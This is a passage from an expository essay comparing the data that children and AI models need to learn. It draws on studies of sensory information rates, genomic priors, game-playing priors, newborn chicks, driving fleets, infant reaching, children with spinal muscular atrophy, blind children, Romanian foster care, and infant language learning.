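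Comparing 10 bits a second with a model's training data is also mismatched, because the human figure covers information that someone used or remembered, while the token count covers everything the model was trained on. The Abu Dhabi team's largest model has far too few parameters to store its training text word for word, so it must have discarded most of its input too.

### Why the answers differ by so much

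The table below puts all these estimates on one scale. It compares what a twelve-year-old has taken in over 200 million waking seconds with 40 trillion tokens of text, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits when counted by entropy. The rate for the visual cortex comes from *The restless brain*, whose estimates are rough. Its figure for the optic nerve is a tenth of the measured one.

| What is counted for the child | Bits a second | Total by age twelve | Who takes in more |
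|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sensing cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ bits | Child, 2,000 times |
| Optic nerves (Knoche) | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | Child, 15 times |
| Signals reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² bits | Model, 80 times |
| Information acted on (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ bits | Model, 80,000 times |
| 100 million words, by entropy | about 3 | 5 × 10⁸ bits | Model, 300,000 times |

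Most of the difference between the estimates comes from how much each one leaves out. Storage size, which LeCun used for text, includes everything a file or cable has room for. Entropy excludes whatever the receiver could have predicted, so the result depends on how much redundancy, or repetition, is taken into account. For example, neighbouring points look alike within a single second of vision, and the same rooms and people reappear over several years.

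Keeping only the information relevant to a task reduces the total far more, and what is relevant depends on the task. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, an early image-recognition program that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each photograph contained 1.2 million bits, but naming its category took only 10. For someone counting the leaves on a tree in the picture, different bits would be relevant.

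### Which comparison to use

Word count is the right measure of how much language a learner needs to become fluent. By that measure, models use tens of thousands to a million times as much as people. This difference doesn't show that people have a better method of learning from text alone, since a child usually hears "cup" with a cup in view. Knoche argues that most of what a word means to a child comes from such experience, and that the word is a label added afterwards.

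The rate of 10 bits a second is better suited to estimating how much a person can deliberately remember. It also bears on the claim by Chiang's character Ana that experience is incompressible. If Zheng and Meister are right, what someone has deliberately remembered from twenty years of life would fit on a memory stick. But a small result may still take a long time to reach, as a short proof can take years to find. Their figure also doesn't cover skills that people can't put into words.

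LeCun's comparison is about whether text leaves out much of what a child could learn about the physical world. The retinal figures support him insofar as vision offers a child at least as much raw information as a model gets from text, but they don't show how much of it the child needs. They also don't show that a machine would need twelve years to get it, since 300 terabytes would fit on about fifteen large hard disks. If an AI does need a long upbringing, the reason must be something other than the volume of data, such as the child's ability to choose where to look, pick things up and get answers from other people.

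## How much of the work is done by evolution and earlier learning?

A child who learns something in an afternoon already has an evolved brain and years of experience seeing, moving and talking, while an untrained network starts with random connection strengths. Knoche considers most comparisons between people and AI models unfair for this reason. Some people go further and call evolution our pretraining. On their view, a newborn resembles a model already trained on trillions of tokens, and childhood is only fine-tuning. The million-fold gap in words would then be weak evidence of how well people learn.

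This reply relies partly on evolution and partly on what a person learned earlier in life. A baby can inherit only what fits in a genome, so we can calculate a limit on evolution's share.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each base pair holds 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and people learn largely by changing the strengths of these connections. Even if the genome did nothing but describe the brain, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses, too little to specify the strength of each one. Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, though he puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, apparently by counting a byte for each base pair. The larger figure doesn't change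 the conclusion. Leading models take up terabytes, as Patel notes, and a single terabyte is more than a thousand times the genome's 750 megabytes.

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates how many bits it would take to list every connection in the human brain. With about 10¹¹ neurons, identifying the one a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37, bits. Listing all 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without recording how strong each one is.

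So a genome can't store trained connection strengths one by one, as a model's file does, but it could contain a short recipe for generating useful ones. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained a network of about 636,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, along with a second network of fewer than 2,000 parameters to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The large network it generated read 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% with full training and 10% by guessing.

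This helps explain how a spider can inherit the ability to build a web, but the same experiments suggest that a compressed skill is often narrow. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained the digit-reading network to sort pictures of clothes, it learned slightly more slowly than a network that started at random. In a test with colour photographs, the inherited connection strengths gave the network a better start but did not make it learn faster after that. A recipe from those photographs did help another network learn to read house numbers, but passing on only the last two layers, which hold the most specialised features, slowed it down.

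Much of what animals inherit seems to be more general than a finished skill. Zador argues that genomes contain rules for wiring a brain, and a rule can be far shorter than the network it produces. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Some inherited circuits help animals learn. Young rats begin to form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, but each rat has to learn its own surroundings. Monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but they still have to learn to recognise individuals. Animals also inherit some complete behaviours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents, and *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

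A genome could also influence how an animal learns and what it tries to achieve. Patel suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters and loss functions. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how much to adjust the network after each error, and a loss function is the formula that scores the errors. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that the loss functions were the more important discovery. In an animal, their counterparts would include hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for company. Knoche finds the best evidence in curiosity. Agent57, a game-playing program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which rewards are so rare that a program exploring at random learns almost nothing.

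Evolution needed the lives of quadrillions of animals to find these rules and drives. Developers may not need to repeat that search, because they can write a short rule into a program once they know it. Knoche expects this to work for simple drives such as curiosity, but thinks rediscovering drives more closely adapted to human life would take a lot of computing.

### Why a short prior can save so much data

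A puzzle that Zador uses shows how a few bits of inheritance can replace a lot of experience. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through all four points and then go on to 42, or anywhere else. It takes k + 1 points to determine a polynomial of degree k, so a learner that has to consider every polynomial up to degree 999 needs 1,000 points, while one that assumes a straight line needs two. That assumption takes only a few words to state, no matter how many points it saves. But if the true curve isn't straight, a learner that assumes a straight line will never find it.

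People bring many assumptions of this kind to a new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much these assumptions help. They designed a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it to remove familiar cues, without changing its layout or rules. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

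| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same disguised background, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
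| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues gone, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests that the average of 20 minutes understates the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues also gave a reinforcement learning program a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. The program needed about 4 million actions whether or not the pictures were familiar, while people had finished the same game in about 3,000 actions with familiar pictures and 6,500 without. In further versions, the program did no worse when the researchers disguised objects or surfaces, but it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The program did have one useful prior, which was to treat similar-looking things similarly, because it used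 a convolutional network, a design that applies the same feature detectors to every part of an image.

The players became about eleven times slower without their visual priors, but the program had needed over a thousand times as many actions as they did. If the same slowdown applied in the smaller game, the program would still have needed more than a hundred times as many actions. Other priors could explain some of that gap, since the players still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move the figure and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, even after hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

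Most of these priors are learned at least partly in childhood, such as knowing what a key is for. The most useful ones appear early, and the order in which they appear roughly matches their importance in the game. Babies can tell objects from their background at about two months, begin grouping similar things at three to five months, and quickly recognize particular objects at 18 to 24 months. The timing doesn't settle whether the early priors are innate, because a two-month-old has already had a lot of visual experience.

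Priors can also mislead people. In another simple game, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes in places the players never explored.

If priors explain much of human speed, then a program with similar priors should be fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested this on 90 simple video games with a program called EMPA. EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that something fixed happens when two types touch, and that the player wins or loses when some type of object runs out. It looks for the set of rules θ that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

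p(θ | observations) ∝ p(observations | θ) × p(θ)

It then plans using the most likely rules, and deliberately tries out contacts between objects it hasn't yet seen touch. Ten types of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. Since 2¹²⁵ is slightly larger than that number, 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations would in principle be enough to identify the right one.

EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. A standard reinforcement learning program without these assumptions was more than a hundred times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than ten thousand times less efficient on 22 of those. Everyone saw plain coloured squares, so people couldn't have relied on pictures of keys and doors. Planning and exploration also mattered, since EMPA failed on many of the games when the researchers made it explore at random.

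The test favoured EMPA in two ways. EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions, so it never had to learn to see. The developers had also written all the games in the same description language that EMPA used for its guesses, so its priors fitted this small world almost perfectly. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in an environment that its priors fit less well, where people's priors come from, and whether machines could learn them from experience alone.

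### Newborn chicks and vision models

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, which they can't do with a baby. In experiments by Justin Wood of Indiana University, 35 chicks hatched in the dark and then spent a week in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning through 60 degrees. The chicks could recognise it from eleven new angles. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) recreated the chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a simulated animal would see while moving around, and trained convolutional networks on 10,000 of the images. The networks could then tell the object from an unfamiliar one at new angles with 68.5–82.6% accuracy, depending on the training method, compared with 50% for guessing.

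Some of this ability came from the networks' design. Before any training, a network with ten layers scored 60.1%, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%. With the best training method, the ten-layer network rose to 88.9%, while the 34-layer network gained only about four points. At least in this task, built-in structure and learning could partly replace each other.

Convolutional networks could be a special case, since their design was inspired by animal vision. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, therefore tested vision transformers, which don't assume how images are laid out in space. Trained on 80,000 images, the transformers did at least as well as the chicks. The researchers estimate that a newborn's brain takes in ten images a second for about twelve hours a day, or about 430,000 on the first day. The computer went through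 its images a hundred times, for 8 million presentations, while a chick would see 3 million images in its week in the chamber at the estimated rate.

The gap in data almost disappears when the network learns from the same small world that the animal has seen since birth. This supports Knoche's complaint about unfair comparisons. It also weakens the idea of evolution as pretraining, because the transformers started with only a general design, yet matched an animal whose vision had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. But recognising a single object is a narrow skill, and the networks had help that the chicks didn't. The researchers trained a final classifier on labelled images to read out each network's answer, usually with examples from eleven of the twelve angles. The transformers still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier was trained on images from only one angle.

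*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) later used the same kind of chamber to show that a built-in prior can replace some experience. Transformers learned to group new objects by shape instead of colour, but most of them failed when the simulated animal could see the room from only a few positions. Convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption about space, usually succeeded even then. The chicks' inheritance also has limits. According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with visible surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

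### Learning to drive

A teenager's twenty hours of driving practice follow sixteen years of life, or about 93,000 waking hours at sixteen a day. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. If we assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

| Fleet | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years awake |
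|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,600 times |

Counting the teenager's whole life reduces the gap by a factor of nearly 5,000 but doesn't close it. Patel estimates that the remaining gap is at least a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. Tesla's mileage falls in that range. Waymo's doesn't, though Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. These figures are rough, because the companies don't necessarily train on every mile their cars drive. A teenager is also still a beginner after twenty hours, and a company that wants to replace human drivers has to do better than that.

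Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's practice with Waymo's data is misleading, but argues that a fair comparison also favours the brain. He says no known general learning algorithm would learn to drive like a person from the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by thirty hours in a real car. If one could, someone would surely have used it already, since this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

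Knoche accepts that a few ideas are still missing, but doubts that it would be so easy. One obstacle is the car's computer. Tesla's current one has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, while a group of chips serving a leading language model typically has about 1,100 gigabytes. Smaller networks generally need more data to perform equally well, so Tesla may need some of those miles because its computer is small. He thinks there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

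Byrnes rejects this explanation, and the car's limited memory doesn't fully answer his objection. Developers could train a much larger driving model in a data centre and test it in a simulator, where it wouldn't have to fit in a car. Knoche's forecast also concerns two years of driving, not thirty hours of practice after a general upbringing.

Language models come closer to what Byrnes describes, at least for some tasks. As Knoche points out, a pretrained model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming tool after reading its manual once. Its earlier learning helps much as a teenager's does. But this quick learning doesn't yet extend to whole new skills, for which developers still hire hundreds of experts to prepare training material. A lack of earlier reading can't explain this limit, because pretraining includes far more text than any person reads.

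## Does a child need to move and act in order to learn?

Part of Chiang's argument is that a mind has to do things to become competent. Researchers can test this by studying children who can hardly move from birth, or who grow up without hands or sight. The idea can mean three things. Bodily action might be necessary for thought, so that a child who couldn't act would never learn to reason. It might only make learning faster. Or it might be necessary only for bodily skills, such as walking and catching.

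### What acting adds to watching

A baby who holds a rattle can turn it over, or bang it again to find out whether the noise comes back, while a baby who only watches sees just what other people do with it.

One advantage of acting is that the learner can choose what to find out next. Suppose a toddler has 63 slopes, each slightly steeper than the last, and wants to know which is the steepest they can walk down. If they start in the middle and halve the range after each try, they need six tries, because there are 64 possible answers, including "none", and 2⁶ is 64. If someone else picks the slopes at random, with repeats allowed, the child has to be given both the steepest safe slope and the one just above it, which takes about 95 tries on average. Real toddlers are not this methodical, but any learner who can choose to test what they don't know saves time in this way.

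Acting also helps a child learn whether one event causes another or only tends to come before it. A child may notice that the dog often barks just before the front door opens. Statisticians write P(opens | barks) for the chance that the door opens when the dog has barked, and P(opens | do(barks)) for the chance that it opens when someone makes the dog bark. Watching teaches the child only the first probability, which is high because visitors set off the dog and then come in. A child who teases the dog into barking when nobody is outside discovers that the second is close to zero.

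Finally, a child who moves on their own can compare the movement they intended with what they then see. When they turn their head, their view of the room shifts, and they know how far they tried to turn. A child being pushed in a pram also sees the view shift, but has no intended movement to compare it with.

Only this last advantage strictly requires muscles. A child who can't move their arms can still choose what to find out and test what causes what by asking someone to drop the rattle again.

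### Kittens in a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effects of seeing and moving. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around the carousel, and a mechanical link carried the other through the same turns in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

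In later tests, the kittens that had walked stretched out their paws as a table edge came near, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens failed these tests.

This is strong evidence that a kitten needs to move to learn to guide its movements by sight. It is much weaker evidence about thought, because the tests measured only whether the kitten made the right movement, not what it had learned about the things it saw. The carried kittens also passed after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so the missing experience had only delayed the skill.

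Later work found that kittens have to learn some of these skills in a fixed order. Hein reports that a kitten can't learn to guide its foreleg by sight until it has learned to guide its walking by sight.

### How much practice walking takes

Infants practise a great deal as they learn to walk. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph and colleagues (2012) recorded children aged 12 to 19 months in free play and counted an average of 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. The Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports a sample of more than 130 infants in a playroom and another 15 at home, with daily totals of 14,208 steps and 102 falls. Those totals are exactly six times the hourly figures, which implies six hours of such play a day. At that rate, an infant would take about 2.6 million steps and fall about 18,000 times in six months of walking.

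Infants' walking practice is also very varied. They walk in short bursts along crooked paths, and many bursts are too short or irregular to count as regular walking. Researchers can't raise babies to walk only in straight lines to test whether this variety matters, so *Variety Wins* used soccer-playing robots and found that varied practice works better.

Adolph and colleagues found that infants fell less and travelled farther as they gained walking experience. But they observed infants' ordinary walking and had no comparison group that practised less. More experienced walkers also tend to be older and have stronger legs, so we can't tell how many of the 2.6 million steps a child needs.

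### Sticky mittens

The best-known attempt to give babies extra experience of acting on objects uses Velcro-covered mittens. Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, but if they swat a Velcro-covered toy while wearing the mittens, it sticks. In the first study, by Amy Needham and colleagues, parents played this game with their babies for ten minutes a day for two weeks. The babies then made seven reaches in four minutes, compared with five for untrained babies.

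Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed that study and 17 later ones. The main evidence for better reaching came from two papers by Klaus Libertus and Needham, who measured how much of the time babies spent reaching for and grasping a rattle:

| What the babies did for two weeks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wore sticky mittens | 12% | 30% |
| Watched a parent move the toy and touch it to their hand | 5% | 12% |
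| Received encouragement only | 11% | 16% |
| Had a toy attached to the wrist | 8% | 13% |

The mittens group gained the most, but it had started at more than twice the level of the group that watched, and those two groups both improved by a factor of about two and a half. That head start also makes it harder to interpret a follow-up a year later, in which the mittens group held a toy for 56% of a play session and the group that had watched held it for 32%.

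Other teams had less success. One found no improvement right after training, though the trained babies did more grasping two months later. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* compared sticky mittens with ordinary ones. Babies in both groups began to reach more, but only those in ordinary mittens reached significantly more than babies with no training.

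The most careful test is *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study* (van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues, 2022), which published its plan before collecting any data. It randomly assigned 96 Swedish three-month-olds to sticky mittens, to watching or to no training, with 32 in each group. Over the two weeks, babies went from reaching for the toy in an average of 2.5 out of eight trials to reaching in 4, with equal gains in all three groups. Motion sensors on the babies' fingers showed no benefit from the mittens either. The result doesn't show that practice is useless, because the trained babies practiced for only about an hour and a half in total, far less than a toddler does in a single day. But at this age, two weeks of ordinary growth and play made far more difference than the extra training.

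The mittens seem to help babies more with understanding other people. After wearing them for only 200 seconds, three-month-olds watched someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys. When the toys changed places, these babies looked longer if the hand went to the other toy, which suggests that they had expected the person to want the same one. Untrained babies didn't look longer. Van den Berg and Gredebäck consider this effect well supported. *Infant action understanding* reports a similar effect with a tool. Infants who had practised with a cane could copy the goal of an adult who used it.

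It's less clear that the movement itself is responsible. Liu (2019) notes that trained babies attribute a goal only to a person who wears the same mittens and touches the same toys as they did. If the babies had learned what reaching is from their own reaching, they should recognise it with other toys too. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that babies who can't yet reach already see a reach as having a goal, but don't assume that the goal is the object rather than its location.

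Seeing a toy stick to a mitten and come away with it would help to settle that uncertainty, whether the baby or someone else wore the mitten. In *Knowing before doing*, Liu and Almeida (2022) pooled the original data from 650 infants in eight papers and found support for this explanation. What babies understood depended most on whether the action produced a visible effect at the moment of contact and whether it made the person's goal unambiguous. In *Exploring infant action processing*, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) also allow that the mittens may work through the information babies gain by acting. If so, babies might learn the same thing by watching the right events.

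### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 1, the most severe common form, never sit up unaided, and most can't speak clearly. If thinking depended on handling objects and moving around, these children should have great difficulty reasoning.

*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of 22 children with type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan, before treatments for the disease became available. The examiner pointed in turn to six pieces that might complete a pattern, and the child signalled yes or no with an eyebrow, a sound or an eye movement. The median IQ was 120, and no child scored below 100. Ten of the children had never been able to hold up their heads, and their median IQ was the same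 as that of the other twelve. The 13 children who also took a grammar test understood sentences about as well as other children their age.

The researchers chose these children from the clinic's 74 patients with the disease, including only those who could signal yes and no, were in stable health and had complete records. That selection could easily have raised the average, and completing patterns is only one kind of reasoning. Still, the results show that a child can learn to reason well with almost no ability to handle objects.

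Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy can sit but not walk, so studying them can test whether children learn about space by moving around. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviews three small studies of these children. In the first, an experimenter hid a toy under one of three cups and turned the table 180 degrees. The 12 two-year-olds with the disease found the toy as often as healthy children did. In the second, which used a harder hiding game, 14 children with the disease did better than healthy children, perhaps because they were less impulsive. In the third, 12 children with the disease understood words such as "under" and "near" as well as other children did, and were better at using "behind" and "in front of".

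Three of the nine studies that Polido and colleagues reviewed found below-average scores. In one, 12 children with type 1 used their gaze to match pairs on a screen. They matched identical pictures as accurately as healthy children but did worse with colours, letters and numbers. The children with type 1 may have been less used to the equipment, and the researchers found that children who took less part in social life did worse.

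Many children who have received the new treatments also score low. Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, report that 11 of the 20 treated children with type 1 in one group scored below 85. They give three possible reasons: the missing protein may harm the brain directly, the tests often require movement or speech, and these children have fewer chances to explore and meet other children. Lack of movement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since treatment usually improves movement and the untreated children in Milan scored much higher. But the groups are hard to compare, because treatment also keeps alive children who would once have died in infancy.

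People born without hands allow a narrower test. One theory holds that we understand other people's actions by silently imitating them, which should be impossible for someone who has never had the relevant limb. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested people born without arms and found that they perceive and interpret actions normally. A follow-up, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, found that they recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as anyone else but do worse when the display is degraded, so having hands apparently helps when an action is hard to see. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* shows that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth can read expressions efficiently.

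Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, warn against concluding too much from such cases. Someone born without hands has still watched other people's hands for years, and this visual experience may take the place of movement. So the evidence shows that a person can understand an action without having performed it, but not that they could do so without any sensory experience.

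### Blindness, deafblindness and late sight

The development of blind children shows how much a child can learn with far less sensory input. Byrnes thinks vision supplies over 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he gave this figure from memory. If he is right, a child born blind takes in less than a hundredth as much data as a sighted child. But blind children still walk, handle things and ask questions, so we can't tell from their development whether action is necessary for learning.

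Yet blind people do at least as well as sighted people on many tests of thinking. *Enhanced verbal abilities in the congenitally blind* (Occelli, Lacey and colleagues, 2017) found that adults blind from birth did better than sighted adults of the same age and education on every verbal task, and about as well on spatial ones. *Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?* (Rindermann, Ackermann and te Nijenhuis, 2020) compared 249 blind, partially sighted and sighted children in South Africa and Austria. The blind children scored 14 IQ points higher than the sighted children on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

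Blind people's deficits are more specific. Vercillo, Burr and Gori (2016), in *Early Visual Deprivation Severely Compromises the Auditory Sense of Space*, found that blind children aged 9 to 14 have trouble judging how sounds are spaced. Ostarek and Bottini describe a study in which blind people rated the meanings of verbs such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" almost exactly as sighted people did, and another in which they didn't know the usual colours of various animals. People seldom mention an animal's colour when it is normal, so blind people have little chance to hear it.

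There is much less evidence on deafblindness. Byrnes gave no measurements to support his remark that deafblind people grow up just as competent. Turing's example, Helen Keller, shows that touch can be enough for an education in language, at least after a normal start, since she had seen and heard for her first 19 months. Many people who are deafblind from birth also have conditions that affect the brain in other ways, so their average scores would be hard to interpret.

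Children who gain their sight late show that years of touching and moving don't teach a child to recognize by sight what they know by touch. Project Prakash, which the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha founded, provides operations for blind children in India and studies how they learn to see. In 2011 Held, Sinha and colleagues tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within about two days of surgery. The children examined a small block and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they did both by touch and 92% when they did both by sight, but only 58% when they felt the block and then had to pick it out by sight, which is barely better than guessing. Those tested again later had improved greatly, some within days. Other patients could at first separate overlapping shapes only when the shapes moved, but over the following months they learned to do so in still pictures too.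 Fine detail usually remained blurred, so an early lack of sight does leave some lasting limits.

### Which claim survives

The children in Milan are the best evidence that thought doesn't require walking or using one's hands. They could still move their eyes, signal yes and no, and get other people to do things for them, and most could move a little more in their first months. No one has studied a person who never acted in any way, so thought could still require some minimum of control over what happens next.

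Acting speeds up learning when it gives the learner information that watching hasn't provided, as the sticky mittens probably do. The evidence doesn't show that moving by itself generally helps learning, and a good demonstration may sometimes work just as well.

The need for action is clearest for physical skills. The carried kittens couldn't place their paws by sight until they had moved around for themselves, and infants learn to walk by taking thousands of steps a day.

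These claims have very different implications for an AI system without a body. If thought required bodily action, no amount of text would enable such a system to reason. If action only makes learning faster, the system could compensate with more data or by running its own tests in software. If only bodily skills require action, a system would need physical practice to become a competent cook or warehouse worker, but not to learn how insurance works.

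## Does a child need other people in order to learn?

The children in Milan who could hardly move still had people who talked to them, moved things for them and waited for an answer. That help may have made up for much of what their bodies couldn't do. The digients in Chiang's story also need human trainers, which makes their upbringing slow.

Other people give a child at least three things. They provide care, including food, comfort and someone reliable to turn to. They respond, so a child who babbles or points soon learns what effect it had. And they pass on what earlier generations worked out, including language. These are hard to study separately because the same few people usually provide all three. A machine doesn't need comfort, as far as anyone knows, and it can get much of its inherited knowledge from a library, but it can get responses only from someone or something that reacts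 to it.

### Care in Bucharest

Romania once kept tens of thousands of abandoned children in institutions, where each carer typically looked after many children and the children ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed schedule. Nelson (2007) describes the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a trial of foster care as an alternative. The researchers examined 187 children under 31 months old in the city's six institutions for young children and excluded 51 for medical reasons. They drew numbers from a hat to assign 68 of the remaining 136 to foster care and 68 to stay in the institutions. Foster care hardly existed in the city, so the project recruited and paid 56 foster families.

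Earlier studies had compared adopted children with those left behind, but families may have chosen the healthier ones. The draw removed that problem. The table gives average scores on a test of general development at age three and a half and on an IQ test at four and a half. The last row covers children born in the same maternity hospitals who had always lived with their parents.

| Group | Score at 3½ | IQ at 4½ |
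|---|---|---|
| Drawn to stay in an institution | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Drawn for foster care, all ages | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Placed before 18 months | 94.4 | 84.8 |
| Placed at 18–24 months | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Placed at 24–30 months | 80.1 | 78.1 |
| Placed after 30 months | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Always lived with their parents | 103.4 | 109.3 |

Foster care raised the children's average IQ at age four and a half by nearly eight points. The true benefit was probably larger, because the researchers compared the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, and by that age only 20 of the 68 assigned to stay in institutions were still there.

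The evidence that earlier placement is better is weaker. The four age groups differed significantly at three and a half but not at four and a half, when the oldest group had only eight children. Children who moved earlier had also spent longer with their families by the time of each test. When the researchers compared early and late movers after similar periods in foster care, the early movers scored six or seven points higher, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) reports that the advantage of moving before 24 months had disappeared by ages eight and twelve, at least for IQ. For language, the important age seemed to be about 15 months.

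The benefit of foster care itself lasted. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022), Humphreys, King and colleagues tested 95 of the original children at 18. Those assigned by lot to foster care had an average IQ of about 73, compared with 65 for the others and 95 for young people who had never lived in an institution. The institutions may not account for all of the remaining gap, because the abandoned children had weighed nearly 600 grams less at birth than the young people who had never lived in one.

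Humphreys and colleagues also examined what explained foster care's effect on IQ. The quality of care that observers had recorded in early childhood accounted for about half of the effect. The child's attachment, or how securely they relied on their carer, accounted for 71%. (The two overlap because better care leads to more secure attachment.) Height, weight and head size explained none of it. This fits Gopnik's idea that children are free to explore because adults protect them. But a foster mother also talks to the child, answers and brings toys, and the project's social workers had training in how to encourage children's language. The trial shows that a family is much better for a child's mind than an institution, but it can't separate the benefit of affection from that of conversation.

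### A live speaker and a recording

Experiments on language can separate the words a baby hears from the person who says them. Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of any language, but between six and twelve months they get worse at telling apart sounds their own language doesn't use. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tried to reverse this decline in nine-month-old Americans from English-speaking homes. The babies came to twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, five hours in all. Each time, a Mandarin speaker read to them from children's books for ten minutes and played with toys for fifteen, making eye contact and using their names. A control group had the same sessions in English.

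The researchers then tested the babies on two Mandarin consonants that differ only in how quickly the sound reaches full loudness. A loudspeaker repeated one of them, and a mechanical toy rewarded the baby for turning when it changed to the other. The score was

(% of changes at which the baby turned + % of unchanged trials at which the baby did not turn) ÷ 2,

so a baby who turned at random would get about 50%. The Mandarin group averaged 65.7% and the English group 56.7%. Five hours had brought the Mandarin group level with babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

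In a second experiment, Kuhl and colleagues filmed the same speakers with the same books and toys. Fifteen babies watched the films and 13 heard only the sound. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard English, even though the recordings contained about 50,000 Mandarin syllables and the live sessions only 33,000.

The groups were small, and the live and recorded sessions were separate experiments, so babies weren't randomly assigned to a live speaker or a recording. Six of the 16 babies who began the live Mandarin sessions did not finish, compared with one of the 16 who began the films. The babies also paid less attention to recordings. On a five-point scale, observers rated their attention at 3.5 for live Mandarin, 2.8 for the films and 1.5 for sound alone. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because the babies who watched the films paid far more attention than those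 who only listened, but learned no more. The experiments don't show what the live speaker added. It may have been eye contact, looking at the toy while naming it, or reacting to what the baby did.

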